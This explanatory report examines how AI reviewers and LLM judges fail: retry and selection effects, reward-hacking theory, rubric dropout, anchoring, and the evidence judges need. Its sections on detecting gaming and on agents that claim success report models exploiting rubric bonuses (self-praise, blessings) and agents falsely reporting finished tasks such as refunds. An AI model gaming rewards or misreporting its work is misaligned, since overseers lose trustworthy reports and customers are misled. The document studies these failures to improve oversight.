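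This calculation assumes that every complaint is equally hard, but difficulty varies a great deal. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 complaints resemble the charger case, and the classifier mislabels them 95% of the time. Redrawing each label until one passes leaves 94.6% of these complaints with a wrong label. For the other 900, it lowers the error rate from 6.1% to 5.6%. Overall, 14.5% of the approved labels are wrong, compared with 13.9% without redrawing, because the hard complaints that the reviewer had rejected are now approved, mostly with another wrong label.

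A much better reviewer does not remove the problem. Suppose the company's new reviewer catches 90% of wrong labels and still rejects only 2% of correct ones. This is what happens to the 100 hard complaints:

| Attempts allowed | Approved with a wrong label | Approved with the right label | Still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 12.7 | 62.7 |
| Unlimited | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 |

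The audit works well with one attempt, because about 86 of these complaints go to a person. If attempts are unlimited, none go to a person and two thirds end up with the wrong label. Limiting retries therefore protects the items that are hardest for the classifier.

Adding more reviewers may not help either, since they can miss the same errors. In data that Iyengar analyzed, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

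Upgrading the classifier can also raise the reviewer's false-accept rate. Iyengar compared 17 models on a programming benchmark, using a larger set of tests to find programs that the standard tests had wrongly passed. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A company that replaces its classifier should therefore measure its reviewer's false-accept rate again.

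### Choosing the best of several candidates

Selection works when right answers score higher than wrong ones. On the charger complaint, the wrong label may score higher, because the classifier can cite the refund rule to support it. Suppose half of the drafts say "safety incident", which is correct, and half say "billing", and that 20% of the "safety incident" drafts and 60% of the "billing" drafts get full marks. Only a quarter of the drafts with full marks are then right, so choosing the best of ten gives the right label about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for picking a draft at random without the reviewer.

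Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, examined where a pipeline loses right answers. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, planned disaster-response work by linking some of 26 software tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. For each of 183 tasks, the pipeline generated many candidate plans and checked that each was well formed and matched the tools' declared inputs and outputs. It then chose the plan that came up most often. These are three of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

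| How the model generated plans | Tasks with a correct plan among the candidates | Tasks where the pipeline chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 |
| Independent attempts with the tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |

The prompt accounted for a gain in correct plans that had seemed to come from tree search, since independent attempts with the same prompt did just as well. Tree search is supposed to build on promising partial answers, but Chen and colleagues found that the search program was generating complete plans one after another without using earlier ones to improve later ones.

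Across eleven sets of results, the pipeline found a correct plan but then chose a wrong one on 18 to 34 tasks. The format check did not cause these losses, since it never removed the last correct plan for a task, but it did let through the wrong plans that were chosen. Chen and colleagues examined 60 of the losses and found a real error in 57, either the wrong tool or the wrong information passed from one step to the next. On one task, 22 candidates chose the same wrong tool and only two were right. Choosing the most common plan is unreliable when a model repeats the same mistake, as the complaint classifier does with refunds.

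Chen and colleagues found that adding a verifier made plan selection less accurate than voting alone. The verifier was given the tools' specifications and chose among the three most popular plans. It corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones. One likely reason is that the vote was already right on at least about two thirds of tasks, so the verifier had more right choices to overturn than wrong ones to correct. It may also have favored longer plans, since 52.6% of its harmful changes added steps, compared with 27.8% of its helpful ones. The study covers one benchmark and two fairly small models, and a better verifier might do more good than harm.

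### When does optimizing a proxy backfire?

The theory of this problem comes from research on training. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the developers really want, as a rubric score is for a correct label. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

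where J is the average reward that a way of behaving earns. In other words, some change that raises the proxy would lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

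Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackable proxies are very rare. If an agent may behave in any way, including at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all behavior exactly as the true reward does. Useful exceptions exist when the agent has a finite set of options. But the definition is strict, because a single harmful change in behavior makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find that change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later, less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward for the model's starting behavior. Such a proxy is hackable if the behavior that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting behavior.

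Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes along the way. They treated a large reward model, which scores answers, as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, either by choosing the best of n candidates or by reinforcement learning. The true score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's, the true scores followed these curves:

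best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects the damage from further optimization. With best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

The formulas also help explain why training is the strongest form of pressure. For best of n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles d. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from where the previous one ended. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger d than best of n to produce the same effects, so the same value of d does not mean the same pressure for both methods.

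Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human or AI comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The predicted dependence on M fitted the paper's experiments well. If we ignore constants, 300,000 comparisons support a gain only about 40% larger than 600 do. Optimizing beyond what the data support brings no further benefit and may do harm.

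### Dropping criteria at random during training

Rubric scores show the same rise and fall. Mahmoud and colleagues documented it on medical and science questions, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later tested a remedy in the same two fields in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they removed a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the judge scored them all on the same remaining criteria so that the scores were comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on the steps that include it.

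To measure quality independently, Yang and colleagues tested the model every 20 steps on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. The cheap judge used in training, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and so did a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a fixed rubric, the stronger judge's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that was always too strict or too lenient by the same amount could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

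| Training rubric | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mainly late in training, and it slowed the decline without stopping it. With half the criteria dropped, the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the fixed rubric. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than the fixed rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

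Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Almost all of these results come from single runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped independently. Those runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for training with the fixed rubric. Chance could therefore explain the smaller gains in medicine, but it is less likely to explain the seven-point gain in science.

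Dropout also cannot supply a missing criterion, so the company would have to repair the complaint rubric before training began.

### Detecting gaming during training

A strong judge may be too expensive to run throughout training, so developers may have to look for signs of gaming in the answers. One sign is an answer that merely claims to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give such answers high scores, but their mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 when the judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

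Detection methods are hard to test on ordinary training runs because nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which researchers know when it began. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each of these four biases on instruction-following and health tasks and recorded the ordinary score separately.

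In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias. The gaming began between steps 68 and 478, and was counted only when there was both a gap between the two scores and frequent use of the feature in high-scoring answers. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without an added bias raised it to 47.4.

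The model generally learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good answers. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. In health, blessings were about equally common in both, and the model exploited them by step 68. A quotation in the complaint rubric probably accompanies many correct labels, so training might reward it early.

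Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to find when the gaming began. It had access to the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones and then narrowed the range, coming within 20 steps of the reference point on average. A general coding agent was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs, because a single answer with a blessing does not look suspicious. The comparison included only runs in which gaming occurred, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias, whereas a real judge may have several.

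### Changing the rubric without losing the measure

Developers can also rewrite the criteria during training so that the model has no fixed target to exploit. But scores from before and after a change are not comparable. If the complaints department replaces two criteria and the pass rate falls from 97% to 90%, the classifier may have become worse, or the new rubric may be stricter.

Rubric Dropout avoids this problem by changing only the training reward and keeping the full rubric for evaluation. But a stable measure is not enough. On the training questions, the large medical model scored about 98% on the full rubric with and without dropout, which did not reveal that its answers to other questions were getting worse. The decline was visible only because a different judge scored different tasks. Since peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, developers who tracked that separate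 score could have got most of dropout's benefit by stopping training earlier.

Wahi's system sets aside part of its test cases before optimization begins. The program that rewrites the instructions has no access to them, and the system records only their overall pass rate. In the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which suggests the improvement was real. For some other test sets, the system held back only four to eight cases, so one case could move the pass rate on those cases by 12 to 25 points.

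The complaints department could set aside 200 complaints with labels that staff have checked, and never use them for feedback or training. If the classifier mislabels 15% of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points. With a sample this size, the department would usually notice a rise to 25%, but it couldn't distinguish 15% from 13.9%. If managers repeatedly use these complaints to choose between versions of the classifier, the classifier is being selected to do well on them as well as on the review. The department would then need a new set, and it should score the current classifier on both sets before retiring the old one.

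## What does a reviewer miss because of what it is shown?

Even with a sound criterion about burning, a reviewer will miss the misclassified charger complaint if it sees only the label "billing" and the classifier's explanation. Suppose that explanation is "The customer wants a refund and reports no hazard". The label fits the explanation, so the reviewer passes it without checking either against the complaint.

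A better reviewer would not help. Suppose another customer wants a refund because a charger came in the wrong color, and the classifier writes the same label and explanation. "Billing" is now correct, but the reviewer receives the same text, so it is as likely to reject this correct label as the earlier wrong one. Youden's J is zero in cases like these. Stricter instructions might make the reviewer reject 30% of both instead of 5%, but J would still be zero.

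### When the reviewer sees only the result

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this effect with a simulated support desk. A script handles each refund request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. A program then copies the run and adds one fault to the copy. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged: the agent skips the eligibility check, refunds the wrong amount, looks up the policy for a product that doesn't exist, or looks up the order again instead of reading the policy.

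A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It tended to flag certain kinds of request whatever the agent had done, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so faults that can occur only in refunds seemed easier to catch. Mohammadi corrects for this with paired discrimination (Δ), a form of Youden's J for matched pairs, which is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged.

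In a further test, Mohammadi varied both what the judge saw and what the instructions asked it to do. These are the results for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged:

| What the judge saw | What it had to check | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Each step | About 0 |
| Every step | The reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Each step | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the agent's steps, but its instructions also mattered. A judge that saw everything but was told to check only the reply still caught every skipped eligibility check and every wrong refund. However, it missed most of the runs in which the agent never read the policy.

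The judge also did not check everything, even with full evidence. In another 50 faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented sentences to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when no step involved a subscription. The judge that checked each step flagged one of the four sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared. It flagged the other three only once in total across 42 runs.

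The advantage of seeing the steps depends on which faults occur. When Qwen2.5-14B ran the support desk itself, 13 of 60 runs broke the procedure or ended wrongly, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. Those faults are visible in the reply, and the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, while the step-checking judge flagged 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs without faults, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The sample is small and covers one modest model, so it does not establish which judge would be more useful in practice.

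### The wrong clinical code

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same method to medicine. The study started with 193 correct runs in a simulated hospital record system, where an agent looks up test results and orders drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, and had six open-weight models judge them. The judges saw four different amounts of evidence. These are their average results when the instructions told them to inspect each step:

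| What the judges saw | Δ, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones, even when the error changed the answer. For example, a misreported laboratory value appears in the answer, but the judge cannot check it without the patient's record. For misreported values alone, also showing judges the record system's responses raised Δ by 0.64.

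Some of the eight types of error were easier to catch than others. The table compares the judges, when they could see all the evidence, to two automatic checks. The first is the benchmark's grader, which has reference answers and rules for the orders. The second is a rule checker, which has no reference answers and tests things like patient identity, dosage and whether the agent looked up a required test result.

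| Error | Grader | Rule checker | Average judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| Test result ignored | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Required test result never looked up | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 100% | 70% | 49% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Valid but wrong code | 100% | 0% | 95% |

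Ordering under the wrong code is the error most like a misclassification. Hospitals identify tests, drugs and referrals by standard codes, and in 60 of the faulty runs the agent placed an order under a code that exists but means something else. The final answer was always the same as in the correct run, so a judge that saw only the task and the answer could not tell the two runs apart. A check that the code is on the permitted list would also pass the wrong code.

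The rule checker missed all 60 errors because none of its rules compares the code in the order with what the patient needs. The fault is in its criteria, whereas a judge that sees only the answer lacks evidence. Judges with all the evidence could compare the code with the task. They caught 95% of the errors on average, and a majority vote of the six judges caught all of them.

The complaints department could make the same mistake if its software stores categories as numbers. The classifier might write "Sent to the safety team because the charger scorched a table" but enter the number for billing. The explanation is right and the number is a valid category, but the complaint goes to billing. To catch the error, the reviewer has to see the stored number, know what it means and compare it with the complaint.

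Showing judges more material does not always help them. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. In some of those runs, Ghafouri had also put the false value into the reasoning, which may have made the value look confirmed. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for runs that the judges had wrongly called safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Those nine are application errors, because the judge had the evidence.

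The errors were artificial, with one in each run, and scripts rather than an agent produced 32 of the 34 correct runs that involved medication orders. The detection rates therefore don't measure how often judges would miss a real agent's mistakes, but they do show which evidence is needed to catch each kind of error. Auditors can insert errors in the same way to find out what their own reviewer cannot see.

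### Agents that claim success

An agent's account can mislead a reviewer even when the reviewer sees more than that account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund.

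Advani examined 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (about 6% of all runs) ended in false success. False success made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. That check may have reduced false claims, but telecom also differs from the other two domains in other ways. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

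On AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use apps for tasks such as shopping and payments, the figure was 75.8% of failures. This covers only runs in which the agent reported a result, from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani left out two other designs because they always reported success when they finished.

Five models then judged a sample of the tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored each combination of model and instructions by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

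Advani attributes this to confident wording. Three of the judges gave higher completion scores, by 0.27 to 0.36, to runs that ended in phrases such as "successfully processed" than to runs that ended in an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so judges are right to give it some weight. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of failed runs, turning them into confident claims of success. Two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. However, removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so confident wording can't be the only reason the judges did so badly.

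The AppWorld judges saw only a list of the agent's requests to the apps, without a closing message. Their best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that they took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, even if it had only read data and changed nothing. A warning that read-only requests can't complete such tasks raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54.

The AppWorld result is weaker evidence than it looks because every run in the sample had failed. The test compared runs where the agent falsely claimed success with runs where it admitted failure. A judge that correctly and confidently called every run a failure would have scored 0.5, so a low score does not show that the judges mistook failures for successes.

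When each method flagged 10% of the runs on tau2-bench, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell from about 0.83 to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier had learned how false claims tend to be worded in one setting, and it did not check whether the agent had done the work.

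### Checking what the agent changed

Instead of judging the agent's account, a reviewer can check the record the agent leaves behind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares the two approaches on 2,160 airline and retail runs from tau2-bench. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with a stored answer. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions. A third method, the boundary check, uses no model and only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

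The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. The boundary check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% of runs and with the judge on 78.2%.

To find out which method was right, two people labeled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. In 11 runs, the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as canceling a reservation when the airline's policy did not allow it. Im also tested stronger judges on these 120 runs, with and without the policy document.

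| Method | Agreed with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy document did little to help the weaker model and made the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, reject most of the correct runs. The extra evidence changed the mix of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors without making it more accurate. In the clinical study, by contrast, the record system's responses helped the judges tell correct work from incorrect work. The results may differ because judges can compare a laboratory value directly with a record but have to interpret a policy. The two people in Im's study also found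 policy compliance the hardest question to agree on.

The boundary check's perfect score on the 11 runs with forbidden changes overstates how well it works. Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the check looks for. The check also has information that the judges lack about whether each task requires a change. It caught 24 of the 53 runs in which people found a wrong decision about changing the database. Most of the runs it missed contained an expected change with the wrong content or timing. A similar check on the complaint pipeline would confirm that the software had stored a category, but not that the category was right.

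Missing evidence can also cause false rejects. In some of Im's runs, a verifier had to approve each change before the agent made it, but it received a digest with only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a database response, so the verifier couldn't confirm it and repeatedly rejected a legitimate change. In another, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Retail responses exceeded the limit 59.4% of the time, and airline responses 27.5%. Im did not measure how many false rejects the digest caused, but the two cases show that a company should check the exact text its reviewer receives.

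### Seeing the proposed label first

A reviewer normally sees the classifier's label before making its own classification. In people, this can lead to anchoring, a bias toward the first answer they see. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

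Most of the evidence on proposed labels also concerns people. The closest test with a model is in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), which used 441 items from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the items into three classes, and an older classifier had got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 classified the items with and without a note that gave a wrong label as the earlier result. This was the older classifier's own label if it had got the item wrong, and a randomly chosen wrong label if it had not.

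| | No earlier label | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was wrong: GPT-4.1 corrected it | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Classifier was wrong: GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Classifier was right: GPT-4.1 gave the right label | 76.3% | 68.5% |

Seeing the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections. GPT-4.1 classified 167 items correctly without the note, but it switched to the note's wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%) when it saw the note. If an audit passed every label that GPT-4.1 agreed with, its false-accept rate would be 65.8% without the note and 81.5% with it. Anchoring raised this rate, but most of the false accepts would have occurred anyway because the two models made the same mistakes. Blind relabelling, in which the reviewer classifies the item without seeing the proposed label, would not remove those false accepts.

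The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so it didn't measure how many false rejects showing one might prevent. The note also included an attempt number and a statement that the item was a revision. Mentioning only the revision made almost no difference, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the label and the attempt number.

A warning to disregard the note prevented any measurable loss of accuracy on items the classifier had got right. On items the classifier had got wrong, the note still lowered the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not prevent anchoring either.

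Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested eight models on numerical scores, where anchoring can cause false rejects. Each model scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after being shown a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when shown an earlier score. The pass rate fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a pipeline sends a revised answer back to the reviewer with its old failing score attached, the reviewer may therefore score the revision too low.

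A label can affect a verdict even when it is not a proposed answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models compared two summaries written by the same language model, but the prompt attributed one to an older type of program. Adding these labels shifted a substantial share of verdicts toward the summary with the more favorable label. The study did not test class labels.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people on each quotation. When the workers could not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority chose 40% of them. Showing the suggestions raised that to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers also became more confident, but not faster.

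Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also distorted the measurement of its performance. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. A complaints department would have the same problem if it asked staff to approve a classifier's labels and then measured the classifier's accuracy against those approved labels. The themes were subjective, so some of the suggestions that people accepted may have been reasonable. Experts were also affected in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

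People do not always accept a suggested label. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong labels that a model suggested. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that the effect of a suggestion depends on the material. At least 11 people classified each object in a set of photographs after seeing a proposed class, and people who saw no proposal also classified a smaller sample of objects. For kitchen objects, the proposal raised the share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points. In one set of street scenes it raised the share by 6.1 points, and in another it had no such effect. The researchers suggest that anchoring on the proposed class is stronger when objects are hard to tell apart.

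Penquitt and colleagues then applied a statistical correction, which cut the excess for kitchen objects from 16.8 to 7.2 points but removed only 0.6 points for the street scenes with a 6.1-point bias. The method adjusts the spread of many people's answers about the same object, so a company can't apply it directly to a reviewer that gives one verdict on each complaint. Changing the order of the work is simpler. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), which labeled sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, the main annotators made their own decisions before anyone considered the model's answers. Senior experts then reviewed a selection of the disagreements.

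## How can one tell that an audit's criteria are misconfigured?

The complaint audit passed 96.8% of its labels, and another reviewer with the same four criteria would have returned almost the same verdicts. A manager who saw only these results would have no reason to suspect that 135 of the approved labels were wrong. To find out, the company has to test the reviewer on cases where it already knows the right verdict, or have someone reread complaints that passed.

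### Pass rates and agreement can mislead

A high pass rate can mean that the classifier is accurate or that the reviewer accepts nearly everything. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes, a judge that accepts every answer produces a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy. The reviewer in the complaint audit comes close to accepting every label. Given its error rates, its pass rate exceeds the share of correct labels unless more than about 98% of the labels are correct.

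*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had already checked the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy looked high. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, a fall in the valid share from 92.5% to 80% lowers the pass rate only from 94.4% to 91.8%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

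*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The adjusted odds that a model misjudged its answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

In principle, a company that knows its reviewer's error rates can work back from the pass rate p to the classifier's error rate:

e = (1 − r − p) / (1 − a − r)

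For the complaint audit, this gives (0.98 − 0.968) / 0.08 = 0.15, which is correct. But dividing by such a small number magnifies chance variation. If ten more complaints happened to fail, the estimate would rise from 15% to 27.5%.

Agreement with people can be misleading for the same reason as overall accuracy. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs, no more than half supported the benchmark's label. Three language models then chose the better sentence in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did, but a validator that accepted every label unread would also have agreed about 95% of the time.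 The models caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%.

Nineteen pairs are too few for precise estimates, and the gap was smaller in a French dataset with 112 unsupported labels. The models caught 38% to 46% of those labels, and one person caught 50%.

Pairs that a model wrongly rejects can also distort later results. Among pairs whose labels people supported, other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those Tang and Qu's main AI validator flagged than on those it accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' average score by 5.6 points. If a company measures its classifier only on complaints that passed review, the result may look better partly because the reviewer removed difficult complaints with correct labels.

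Agreement among AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, which gives the figure of about two votes mentioned earlier, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

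### A stable average can conceal changed verdicts

A pass rate that stays the same from month to month may also reassure managers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) examined how much individual verdicts can change while the average stays steady. The study used 500 mathematics and coding prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini every time. It judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini.

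Yorke tested eight versions of the judge's instructions and ran each unchanged version at least twice. The last column gives the share of outcomes that changed between two versions, minus the average share that changed when those versions were rerun.

| Change to the default instructions | Change in average score (0–100) | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, simply run again | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
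| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed. Of these, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini, so they nearly canceled out in the average. In an earlier, less controlled test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the average by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 main runs.

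These rates are probably higher than most audits would see. Yorke chose two models that score about equally on the benchmark, so many of the comparisons were close calls. Yorke also cites a study of four judges in which reruns changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts. But a complaints department can easily measure its own rate by reviewing the same 1,000 complaints twice and counting the individual verdicts that change.

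A low rate of changed verdicts on a rerun would not show that the verdicts are right. When GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but it also called far more ties. Yorke lacked human labels for nearly all of the prompts and so could not say which version was more accurate.

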